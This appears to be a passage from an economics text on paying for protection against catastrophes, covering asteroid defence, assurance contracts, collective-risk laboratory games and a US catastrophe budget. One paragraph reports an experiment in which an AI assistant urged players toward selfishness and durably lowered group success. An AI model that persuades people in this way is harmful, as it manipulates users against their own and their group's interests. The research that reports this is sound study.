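In December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope spotted an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that was big enough to destroy a city and had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. In January the estimated chance passed 1 per cent, the level at which NASA must alert the rest of the US government. NASA also notified the United Nations. The estimate peaked at about 3 per cent in February, and then further observations reduced it to almost zero.

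The alarm showed that a search can protect people cheaply. Astronomers ruled out the threat by measuring the orbit more precisely, without having to launch anything. If the asteroid had been on course to hit, governments would have had just under eight years to respond. DART took about six years from first funding to collision, so a similar mission could have arrived in time only if somebody had agreed to pay for it fairly soon.

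### What the spending implies about the value of a life

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, worked out how much a life would have to be worth for American spending on asteroids to be the right amount. She starts with two yearly risks. An asteroid big enough to cause what NASA calls a "possible collapse of civilization" strikes about once in 700,000 years. One that could cause mass casualties in a smaller area strikes about once in 20,000 years, and it has a 2 per cent chance of hitting the United States, which covers 2 per cent of the Earth's surface. Adding the two gives

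1/700,000 + 0.02 × 1/20,000 ≈ 2.4 in a million per year.

Chevalier guesses that NASA's work since 2015 has halved this risk. She counts ten years of benefit for 340 million Americans and puts the cost, generously, at 3 billion dollars:

½ × 2.4/1,000,000 × 10 × 340,000,000 = 4,080 lives

3,000,000,000 ÷ 4,080 ≈ 735,000 dollars per life.

She rounds this to 0.75 million dollars, a tenth of her benchmark of 7.5 million. If the country values lives at the benchmark, it got ten dollars of benefit for every dollar it spent.

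The calculation multiplies the whole risk by 340 million, which wrongly treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed every American. Without city-sized strikes, the programme saves about 2,430 lives at $1.2 million each. Including them with a realistic death toll hardly changes the result. Even if each one killed a million Americans, halving the risk of such strikes for ten years would save five lives on average.

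Chevalier also assumes that the larger asteroid kills everyone in the country, while NASA speaks only of a possible collapse. If the asteroid killed half of all Americans, the cost per life would be about 2.5 million dollars. That cost would reach the benchmark only if the asteroid killed fewer than one American in six, so the spending still looks low on these numbers.

Whether a country underinvests depends on what its next dollar would buy, but Chevalier's figure is an average over all the dollars already spent, so a low cost per life does not prove underinvestment. Suppose the first billion dollars saved 4,000 lives and the next 2 billion saved only 80. The average would still be 735,000 dollars per life, but each life saved by the last 2 billion would have cost 25 million, and the country should have stopped sooner. Chevalier acknowledges that she assumes constant returns, meaning that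 each dollar buys as much safety as the one before.

### The cheap part of the search came first

Asteroid surveys probably have diminishing returns, because the biggest asteroids are the most dangerous and usually the easiest to find. Dagle writes in *NASA's Planetary Defense Telescope (NEOSM) is Too Important to Cut* that by 2010 astronomers had located nearly all the potentially hazardous asteroids more than a kilometre across, about 1,000 of them. He was campaigning for more money for NEO Surveyor, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate how much was already done. NASA spent less than 13 million dollars on the search in the three years from 2008 to 2010.

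Chevalier's 1-in-700,000 figure is the risk before any effort to reduce it. Once astronomers know that an asteroid will miss, it no longer counts towards the risk. Suppose that the early surveys had eliminated nine tenths of the risk from these large asteroids by 2010. The remaining risk would then have been 1 in 7 million per year, and halving it for ten years would have saved about 243 American lives at more than 12 million dollars each, well above the benchmark. The United States would have spent 3 billion dollars for a benefit to its own people of about 1.8 billion.

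Humanity as a whole would still have gained. The same reduction in risk saves about 5,700 lives worldwide. At the average value of $1 million per life used earlier, those lives are worth $5.7 billion, almost twice the cost. The case then resembles that of the backup spacecraft, which was worth buying for the world but not for the United States alone, except that here the United States did pay.

But ten years is probably too short a period, because a catalogue of orbits and a tested method of deflection stay useful for decades. Chevalier describes the halving of the risk as permanent, with some continuing cost for surveillance. If the benefits last 50 years and later lives count as much as present ones, the cost falls to about 2.5 million dollars per American life, and the programme looks like a bargain again. Her calculation therefore cannot settle whether the United States spends too little,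 because the result depends on what share of the risk remained in 2015 and how many years of benefits are counted.

NEO Surveyor provides better evidence about the value of additional spending. The project needed 174 million dollars in fiscal year 2023 and received 90 million. The Inspector General found that such funding constraints raised the telescope's total cost from about 1 billion dollars to 1.6 billion and delayed its launch by two years. Spending the money on schedule would have been better even if a life were worth much less than 7.5 million dollars, provided that NASA was going to build the telescope anyway.

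Evidence of free riding between rich countries is mixed. Chevalier's generous estimate of European spending is 193 million dollars a year, about half as much per person as the United States spends. Studies also put the value of a European life at about half the American figure, so she concludes that both are underspending to a similar degree. But Hera's cost, spread over five years, is only 80 million a year, or about 18 cents for each resident of the European Union. Europe has other projects, including Ramses, so its actual spending is probably between the two figures. The closer it is to the lower one, the more Europe is relying on the United States.

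### Asking for donations

Donors could have funded a telescope like NEO Surveyor much earlier. The B612 Foundation, a charity co-founded by the former astronaut Rusty Schweickart, announced in 2012 that it would raise the money for Sentinel, an infrared space telescope to hunt for asteroids. It expected the mission to cost about $450 million but raised only a small fraction of that. NASA, which had agreed to help with communications and tracking, ended the agreement in 2015 after the foundation missed its deadlines, and the foundation later gave up on the telescope.

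Free riding is an obvious explanation, but donors may also have doubted that a small charity could build a spacecraft, or expected NASA to build one eventually, as it is now doing.

In 2015 the economist Alex Tabarrok gave money to a crowdfunding campaign for a planetary defence system. In Marginal Revolution's *Planetary Defense is a Public Good*, he predicted that the campaign would fail because too many people would try to free ride, though he hoped it would at least attract attention. His own gift is a small exception to the theory that people free ride on public goods.

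Tabarrok had also signed a declaration calling for astronomers to find 100,000 near-Earth asteroids a year within ten years. According to the Inspector General, they found a little over 26,000 between September 2014 and April 2025, or about 2,500 a year.

### Contracts that protect the donor

An assurance contract removes one reason for not giving, which is the risk of losing money on a project that too few other people support. The organiser collects the pledges only if they reach a set target, as the crowdfunding site Kickstarter does.

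Suppose ten people each value a telescope at 100 dollars, and the organiser will build it only if all ten pledge 60 dollars. The table shows what one of them gains, depending on what the other nine do. The last column adds a 5-dollar bonus that the organiser pays to everyone who pledged if the campaign misses its target.

| The other nine | Refuse | Ordinary pledge | Pledge with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
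| At least one refuses | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All pledge | 0 | 40 | 40 |

With an ordinary pledge, a person who expects somebody else to refuse gains nothing by signing. If all ten expect this, they may all refuse, and the telescope goes unfunded even though they all want it. With the bonus, each person does better by signing, whatever the others do, so all ten sign and the organiser never has to pay the bonus. Tabarrok proposed this version in 1998 and called it a dominant assurance contract, because game theorists call a choice dominant if it is best regardless of what others do.

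The result is weaker if the project can go ahead without everyone. Suppose the organiser needs only six pledges. A person who knows that six others have signed gains 100 dollars by refusing and only 40 by signing. The bonus still ensures that somebody signs, but each person would like to be one of the four who pay nothing. This is a form of the volunteer's dilemma. If too many people hold out, the campaign fails and the organiser owes the bonuses. Requiring everyone to sign avoids the problem in a group of ten, but in a group of millions somebody will always refuse.

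The organiser also has to fund the bonus. Raising Sentinel's 450 million dollars at 10 dollars a head would take 45 million pledges. If the bonus were one dollar and the campaign fell just short, the organiser would owe almost 45 million dollars and the telescope would not be built. A business might take that risk if it could set the price high enough to profit when the campaign succeeded. It would have to judge the price well, because some people who value the telescope at less than 10 dollars would sign only in the hope of collecting the bonus.

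Neither contract makes people pay for benefits that go to others. By the previous section's estimate, removing the lifetime risk of dying in an asteroid impact is worth about 14 dollars to an American, and a telescope removes only part of that risk. Someone who cares only about their own safety might pledge a few dollars but not 60, however good the guarantee, and people not yet born cannot pledge at all.

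Assurance contracts suit governments better than crowds, since there are few governments and each can pledge a large sum. Many treaties already work similarly, taking effect only after a set number of countries ratify them. For the 10-billion-dollar backup spacecraft, the United States could pledge up to 6.8 billion on condition that other countries pay the rest, and it would lose nothing if they refused.

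The same offer would be less convincing for the original $80 billion defence. The United States would gain $3.4 trillion from that defence, so other governments could refuse to contribute and still expect it to pay the whole bill.

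## Laboratory games in which a group must pay or everyone loses

Whether a group pays for its own protection depends partly on whether its members trust one another to pay, which researchers can test with small groups and real money. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game that many later studies have copied. Six players start with 40 euros each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 euros into a shared account, then sees what the others paid.

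If the account holds at least 120 euros after the tenth round, the players keep the money they have not paid in. Otherwise, there is a known probability that they all lose it. Nobody gets contributions back in either case. In the original experiment, the money was meant for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

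Milinski and colleagues ran the game with three probabilities of loss, using ten groups for each. Five groups reached the target when the probability was 90 per cent, one when it was 50 per cent, and none when it was 10 per cent.

### What a selfish player would do

An equal share of the target is 20 euros, or 2 euros per round. Paying it leaves each player with 20 euros. The table shows how many euros a player keeps on average.

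| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Pays 20, group succeeds | Pays 20, group fails | Pays nothing, group fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 20 | 18 | 36 |

When the risk of loss is 10 per cent, protection costs more than it is worth, because members of a group that pays nothing keep 36 euros each on average and members of a successful group keep 20. At 50 per cent, the two amounts are equal. Failures at these two risk levels are therefore poor evidence of free riding. The catastrophe is clearly worth preventing only at 90 per cent.

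Suppose the risk of loss is 90 per cent and five of the six players each pay 20 euros. The sixth keeps 20 euros if he also pays 20, but only 4 on average if he pays nothing, because the account then stops at 100 euros, short of the 120-euro target. Reaching the target is therefore a stable outcome. Nobody paying is also stable, because one player cannot raise 120 euros alone and would waste anything he paid.

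Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) proved in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that, when players care only about their average winnings, any outcome other than nobody paying is stable only if the account ends at exactly 120 euros and no player has paid more than 40 euros times the probability of loss. That limit is 36 euros when the probability is 90 per cent, 20 at 50 per cent and 4 at 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, six players paying the limit would raise only 24 euros, so the only stable outcome is that nobody pays.

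Because the 90 per cent game is an all-or-nothing defence, a player needs some trust in the others before paying, and it is possible to work out how much. Let s be the chance that the other five pay exactly 100 euros between them, and suppose that otherwise the group fails whatever the sixth player does. Paying 20 euros is better than paying nothing if

20s + 2(1 − s) > 4, which means s > 1/9.

When the risk of loss is 90 per cent, then, a player should pay even if they rather doubt that the others will, but at 50 per cent they would have to be certain that the others will pay just to break even.

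Half the groups in the 90 per cent condition still failed, and free riding helps to explain why. If five players pay 24 euros each, the sixth keeps all 40. A player who falls behind can hope that the others will make up the difference, since each of them would rather pay up to 36 euros than let the group fail. But each of them may also be hoping that someone else will pay, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

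An exact target also leaves no room for one person to drop out. Huynh and colleagues had language models play the game. In groups of copies of Qwen3-235B, each player typically paid 2 euros a round for nine rounds and almost nothing in the last, and the groups reached the target in only 2 per cent of games. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached it, but when the researchers replaced one Gemini player with Qwen, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. These models are poor stand-ins for people, because four of the five tested paid about an equal share however small the risk was, and four paid even when there was no risk.

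### Later groups did better

Groups have cooperated much more in newer experiments than in the original. Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, ran the game in Bonn, and 15 of 17 groups reached the target without any communication. The researchers had changed one rule, so that players who missed the target lost 90 per cent of their remaining money for certain instead of facing a 90 per cent risk of losing all of it. This kept the average payoffs the same but removed the chance of missing the target and losing nothing.

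The contributions also bought European carbon emission permits, which gave players who cared about the climate another reason to pay. The same motive may explain why every group succeeded in an experiment whose players were people with mental health conditions and others involved in their care. *Quantitative account of social interactions in a mental health care ecosystem* reports that these groups collected about 136 units on average when they needed only 120. The extra units gave the players no further protection, but the organisers had promised to spend all contributions on planting trees.

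Luo and colleagues also tested whether people stop protecting themselves against one danger when another might ruin them anyway. They told some groups that they faced a separate 20 per cent chance of losing everything, even if they reached the target. This second risk made protection worth a fifth less, yet 15 of 17 groups again succeeded. The result is mildly encouraging, because we also face several existential risks at once.

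### Unequal wealth and promises

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested what happens when some players are richer and when players can announce their plans. The experiment involved 240 students and a 50 per cent chance of loss. A computer made everyone's choices in the first three of ten rounds, which left every group with 36 euros in its account. In the equal groups, each player had paid 6 euros and had 34 left. In the unequal groups, three poor players had paid 12 euros each and had 28 left, while three rich players had paid nothing and had 40.

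In half of the groups, players could say twice during the game how much they intended to pay. Nothing bound them to these pledges.

| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The equal groups without pledges did better than the 50 per cent groups in the original experiment, perhaps because the computer had already spent some of their money. Paying another 14 euros left a player with 20, while stopping left 17 on average, so paying the rest was now slightly better than gambling.

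In the unequal groups, an equal split of the remaining bill gave the poor no reason to pay. They would end up with 14 euros if everyone paid another 14, and with 14 on average if everyone stopped. The rich would end up with 26 euros if everyone paid, and with 20 on average if everyone stopped. The rich could make paying worthwhile for the poor by covering more than half of what was still missing, and they did so in the successful groups, where rich and poor players each paid about 20 euros over the whole game. In the failing groups, the rich each paid about 13 euros and the poor about 18. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor players agreed that the rich should have paid more in the later rounds, but only 62 per cent of the rich did.

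With ten groups in each condition, the difference between five successes and two could easily be due to chance. The evidence for pledges is somewhat stronger, since 13 of 20 groups succeeded with them and 7 of 20 without. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication improves results, even in culturally mixed groups. Communication had no effect on genuine free riders, but it helped the more generous players keep contributing when the group had fallen behind.

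Communication can also do harm. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, recruited 1,283 people online for a shorter version of the game, with up to five players and a new disaster in each of five rounds. A player who paid a fair share kept 4 of 10 tokens, compared with an average of 2 if nobody paid. Groups left to themselves met the target in 3.75 of the five rounds on average. When an AI assistant urged each player to be generous, the average rose to between 4.2 and 4.3, but the effect on contributions faded after the first round. When the assistant urged selfishness, groups met the target in 2 to 2.5 rounds, and the effect lasted throughout the game.

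### When nobody knows how much is enough

All of these players knew exactly how much they had to raise. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, predicted that cooperation would typically collapse if countries did not know what would trigger a catastrophe. He predicted that uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity would make no difference.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested both predictions on 400 students in 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and another ten at 1 euro each, and had a separate 20 euros that could not be spent on chips. Every chip bought earned each player in the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost 15 euros. Before buying, the players proposed a group total and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

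Half of the groups knew that they needed 150 chips. The others knew only that the number would be between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel determined it after everyone had paid. In each half, some groups knew the exact size of the loss and others knew only that it would be between 10 and 20 euros.

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the catastrophe. The other two failed because, in each, one player paid far less than promised. None of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold avoided the catastrophe. Sixteen of them bought too few chips to have any chance, and the other four, which had at most a 20 per cent chance, lost on the spin of the wheel. Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no significant effect, as Barrett had predicted.

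The players' incentives explain the collapse. If a group needs 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 135, the tenth can avoid a 15-euro loss by spending 6 euros on the last 15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group already has 150 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Every chip also earns 5 cents, so the buyer gets back only 20 cents of the 1 euro spent.

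The chip is worth 2 euros to the ten players together, so by Samuelson's condition the group should buy it. Each player would have finished with 30 euros if all ten had bought every chip they could, and with 16 on average if nobody had bought any. Because the uncertainty was wide, protection rose in proportion to the number of chips bought instead of being all or nothing, and each player did best by free riding.

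A chip is worth more to its buyer when the range of possible thresholds is narrower. If the range is w chips wide, another chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros, which is more than its 1-euro price only when w is below about 16.

Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that behaviour did change sharply around such a dividing line. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that no group in that experiment succeeded when the range was 100, 30 or 20 chips wide, but 40 per cent did when it was 10 chips wide.

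The effect is weaker when people play for several rounds and can see what others pay. Hurlstone and colleagues ran a ten-round version in Australia in which each player had 40 dollars and groups that failed were certain to lose 90 per cent. Nine of ten groups succeeded when they knew they needed 120 dollars. When the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 240 dollars, groups had a 42 per cent chance of success on average. Free riding was much milder under that uncertainty than the researchers' model predicted, with groups raising 101 dollars rather than the roughly 11 expected from selfish players.

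Halfway through the game, the researchers told ten groups that the threshold was between 108 and 132 dollars. These groups had an average probability of success of 61 per cent, though with so few groups the improvement could be due to chance. A group would have been completely safe if each player had paid 22 dollars, 2 dollars more than an equal share of 120, but only two groups raised enough for that.

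In one large experiment, by contrast, players contributed more when the amount required of the group each round could be anywhere from 50 to 70 units than when it was exactly 60, because they aimed for 70. In the experiment, reported in *Cooperation in the face of disaster* (Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson, 2025), 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines played 20 rounds in groups of four. In the version with an uncertain threshold, each round carried a 40 per cent chance of a check. If a check came and the group had contributed too little that round, its members lost everything they had earned so far.

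This result fits the same arithmetic. For a player with 200 units saved, contributing one more unit within the uncertain range reduced the expected loss by nearly 4 units and cost only 0.6, after counting the player's share of the return on it. Uncertainty about the threshold discourages people from contributing when the range is wide compared with what each could lose.

### From 40 euros to a real catastrophe

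These games make cooperation look easier than it is by telling players the probability of disaster. Most players also know the threshold, the total contribution that would prevent it. Estimates of existential risk, by contrast, rely on judgement, and governments can dispute them. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that studies disagree on whether groups do worse when they don't even know how likely each possible threshold is. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) points out that, outside the laboratory, some people also profit from keeping the public confused about a danger.

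This matters more for some dangers than for others. Engineers can calculate roughly how hard to push an asteroid once astronomers know its orbit, but nobody can calculate how much dangerous research the world can tolerate.

A large enough stake can also outweigh the uncertainty. Suppose the 80-billion-dollar defence from the earlier example might instead cost anything from 50 to 150 billion, and nobody will know the figure until the work is finished. Each extra billion spent within that range would remove a hundredth of the risk, a reduction worth 34 billion dollars to the United States. The United States would therefore have good reason to keep paying, although every group of students failed under the same uncertainty.

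The small stakes in the laboratory make cooperation look easier than it would be with billions of dollars at stake. A student may give up a few euros to be fair or to plant a tree, but a finance minister has less freedom to do so. The games also make cooperation look harder than it is in one respect, because they offer a lower return than some real defences. In the 90 per cent game, 20 euros buys protection worth 36 euros, while the 80-billion-dollar defence is worth a hundred times what it costs, counting the benefit to humanity as a whole.

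The players are also individuals with equal or nearly equal means. None of them can raise 120 euros alone, whereas the United States could pay for an asteroid defence by itself. The games therefore exaggerate how hard it is to provide protection that one country can supply, and are a better model of problems like climate change. Unlike the students, governments can punish free riders. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. On the other hand, the students didn't have to justify their payments to voters.

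Repeated games also make people look more cooperative, because players can learn from a disaster. In Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson's experiment, the Swedish players contributed significantly more under threat even before the first check, while the Filipino players did so only after a check had occurred. Groups that failed a check eventually raised their contributions to around the required level, which people could not do after an extinction. Everyone who could lose money in these games could also pay to prevent the loss, unlike in games where the loss falls on a later generation of players.

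## A catastrophe budget for one government

The US government can raise hundreds of billions of dollars without the cooperation of any other country. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that it should spend up to $400 billion over ten years on reducing the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They use the cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply to transport and environmental rules, and they count only the benefits to Americans.

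They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not it is also an existential one.

### What the money would buy

| Measure | Cost over ten years, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Pandemic defences from the Biden administration's 2023 budget | 176.4 |
| A national network to detect new pathogens in water | 122.4 |
| More staff and money for the Biological Weapons Convention | 0.8 |
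| Measures against nuclear war | 10 |
| AI safety research and governance | 10 |
| Total | 319.6 |

The Biden administration had asked for 88.2 billion dollars over five years, including money for better protective equipment and prototype vaccines. Shulman and Thornley assume that another five years would cost the same. About 94 per cent of the itemised money would go to preventing pandemics. The nuclear measures include taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert. Shulman and Thornley round the total up to 400 billion dollars.

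### From a small cut in risk to 646 billion dollars

The authors assume that the whole package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so an event that killed 5 billion would kill at least five people in nine. If Americans are in as much danger as everyone else, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. The rest is multiplication, plus a discount for the delay:

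0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500 American lives

181,500 × 7,000,000 ≈ 1.27 trillion dollars

1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ 646 billion dollars.

The last line discounts benefits at a rate of 7 per cent a year, so a life saved ten years from now counts for about half as much as one saved today.

Most of these inputs are cautious. The US Department of Transportation's main value for a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, and the bottom of its range was $7 million. Seven per cent is the highest discount rate that the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use. In the calculation, the government also pays the whole bill at the start and gets all of the safety at the end.

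The package costs about 1,210 dollars per person and brings each person a benefit worth about 1,960 dollars. If a year of life is valued at 100,000 dollars, as is common in US health programmes, the same cut in risk is worth about 412 billion dollars to the country, only slightly more than the package costs.

None of this relies on the trillions of possible future lives in Bostrom's argument. About 80 per cent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit, $517 billion, is still more than the package costs.

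Shulman and Thornley leave out distant generations because they expect voters would reject a policy that counted future people in full. Such a policy could justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk.

### When the price rises to a trillion dollars

Suppose another measure would also cut the risk by 0.1 points but cost $1 trillion. Shulman and Thornley point out that this is too expensive for the United States alone, at least on their cautious inputs, but worthwhile for a group of countries that agreed to split the cost. They think the switch from fossil fuels to renewable energy is a real example.

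Free riding between countries matters at this price. A 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing 5 billion deaths saves 5 million lives on average. Those lives are worth about 2.5 trillion dollars at the world average of 1 million dollars per life used earlier, with the same discounting. By Samuelson's condition, the world should buy the measure. But the United States gains only 646 billion dollars, so other countries would have to contribute at least 354 billion for it to have reason to pay the rest.

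Smaller countries could not take the place of the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and its government values a life at about 2 million pounds. A 0.1-point cut in the risk is worth roughly 48 billion dollars to Britain, about an eighth of the cost of even the cheaper package. Britain would therefore not pay for the package alone, though it might contribute to a joint fund.

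The price above which the United States needs partners depends heavily on the inputs. If a life is valued at 11.8 million dollars and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the 0.1-point cut in risk is worth 1.6 trillion dollars to Americans. The country would then gain by paying for the trillion-dollar measure alone, and other governments that believed this figure might wait for it to do so.

### Testing the risk estimates

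Shulman and Thornley take their main risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent. That leaves a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe over the century, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the danger is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

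No event has ever killed 5 billion people, so nobody can check these numbers against past frequencies. Forecasters have to rely on near misses, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, and on trends in technology. The paper describes the AI estimates as the most speculative, and leaving them out lowers the risk per decade from 1.85 to about 0.8 per cent.

The nuclear figure has a different weakness. Shulman and Thornley assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Some scientists doubt that the smoke would have such severe effects, and Shulman himself expects a milder famine than the one in the estimate they cite, though he still expects billions of deaths. Even without nuclear war, the total is still about 1.35 per cent per decade.

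The risk estimates affect the result indirectly, because the benefit depends on how much of the risk the package removes. On Ord's estimates, a cut of 0.1 percentage points removes about a twentieth of the risk. If the true risk were ten times smaller and the package still removed a twentieth of it, the benefit to Americans would fall to about 65 billion dollars, less than a sixth of the cost.

### Testing the 0.1-point cut

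The authors defend the 0.1-point figure with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of possible worlds consistent with our evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 of every 1,000. They call this a low bar but admit that they don't have the space to defend it fully. On their cautious inputs, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so it would not be worth its cost if the true figure were below that.

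They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. The table shows how the benefit to Americans changes with the inputs.

| Cut in risk | Value of a life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| 0.1 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $1.6 trillion | $4 |
| 0.5 points | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

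With the inputs in the last row, the package would pass even if it were only a tenth as effective as the authors expect. The return in the first row is therefore low mostly because they were cautious.

However, a cut of 0.5 points is hard to reconcile with how they would spend the money. Ord's 3 per cent for engineered pandemics comes to about 0.3 points per decade. Even if the pandemic measures eliminated that risk, the remaining 0.2 points would have to come from the 20 billion dollars for AI and nuclear war. They say the 3 per cent should be higher for their purposes, since a pandemic could kill 5 billion people without ending humanity's prospects, but they do not say how much higher.

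### The last dollar

The package's average return, like Chevalier's figure for asteroid defence, can be high even if the last dollars spent are poor value. Suppose that the 20 billion dollars for AI and nuclear war produced 0.06 of the 0.1 points. The other 300 billion would buy only 0.04 points, worth 258 billion dollars to Americans, which is less than the cost. The government should then leave out at least some of the pandemic spending.

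On the cautious inputs, the AI and nuclear measures would pay for themselves if they removed about 0.2 per cent of the danger from those two sources. The pandemic measures would have to remove about 15 per cent of the danger from engineered pandemics, which is possible but much harder to accept without evidence.

One measure can also reduce the value of another. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second, so either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk. Once the government has bought one, the other removes only 0.25 points for the same price.

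The authors argue from this example that spending far beyond what passes the test would add little safety. They conclude that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave future people overwhelming weight, except through measures such as refuges, which mainly help future people. But the same overlap could also make the last items in their package poor value.

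They reply that the inputs are deliberately harsh, and Thornley considers it plausible that every part would pass with more reasonable ones. They also argue that the pandemic measures could be worth funding even without preventing a catastrophe on the scale of 5 billion deaths. Economists estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States 16 trillion dollars. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth 32 billion dollars a year, slightly more than the roughly 30 billion the measures cost. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent one in five to achieve that reduction.

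This is the strongest part of the case because it rests on a disaster that has already happened. The margin is probably wider than it looks, because the 16 trillion dollar estimate was based on an assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the country has since confirmed more than 1.2 million.

### Why the United States has not bought it

The United States spent about 3 billion dollars on biosecurity in 2019, a tenth of what the pandemic measures would cost per year. Shulman and Thornley write that funding has not increased much since, despite Covid-19. Congress considered including 2.7 billion dollars for pandemic prevention in a large spending bill but dropped the funding.

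Free riding between countries can explain why nobody buys the trillion-dollar measure. It explains less well why nobody buys the cheaper package, since the United States would gain from that even if it paid alone. The country might still hope that somebody else would act. If two countries each gained 646 billion dollars from a 400-billion-dollar defence, the formula for the volunteer's dilemma gives a 38 per cent chance that both would wait. If each gained 20 dollars for every dollar spent, the chance would drop to 0.25 per cent. The United States also can't count on foreign governments to test its wastewater or make its laboratories safer.

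Officials may also doubt the numbers. A budget office that expected a cut in risk of only 0.05 points would reject the package on the paper's cautious inputs, even if it had no wish to free ride. But doubts about extreme risks cannot explain why governments also spend little on preparing for floods and storms, which happen every year.

### Votes for relief

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 American counties in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood barriers and emergency training. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the county's vote. At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had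 no detectable effect on votes.

Politicians acted accordingly. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of 3.05 billion dollars a year on relief and 195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about 7 dollars of damage within a four-year election cycle, and about 15 dollars in the long run. Statistical error alone leaves a range of roughly 3 to 27 dollars, but even the low end is well above the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average, and they acknowledge that the next dollar would probably prevent less.

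Healy and Malhotra then tested whether voters failed to reward preparedness because they credited it to the wrong president. If so, projects that began and ended within one term should have won votes, but they did not. Larger projects did not win votes either. Relief paid directly to people, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, won votes, while relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward preparedness spending that went to individuals, because only 0.4 per cent of it did.

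Voters therefore seem to undervalue public goods even after a disaster. The more likely explanation is that people notice a relief cheque and know whom to thank for it. This is not quite free riding, because one vote is as unlikely to win a voter a cheque as it is to win the county a flood barrier, so a purely selfish person has almost no reason to vote for either.

### Voters who say they want prevention

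In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the idea that voters care only about relief. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent said the government should put prevention first, and 20 per cent said relief. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, gave similar results.

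The researchers also described governors running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Governors who spent more on either gained support compared with those who refused to spend more, and the gain was 3.3 times as large for prevention as for relief.

People may sound more generous in a survey than they are when they have to pay, so Gilens and colleagues looked at state referendums on disaster prevention from 1990 to 2022. Voters approved 75 per cent of them, and 82 per cent of the 11 that legislatures had put on the ballot at general elections. Eleven is a small sample, and politicians may have timed some of those votes to follow a disaster, but the results show that voters will sometimes pay for prevention.

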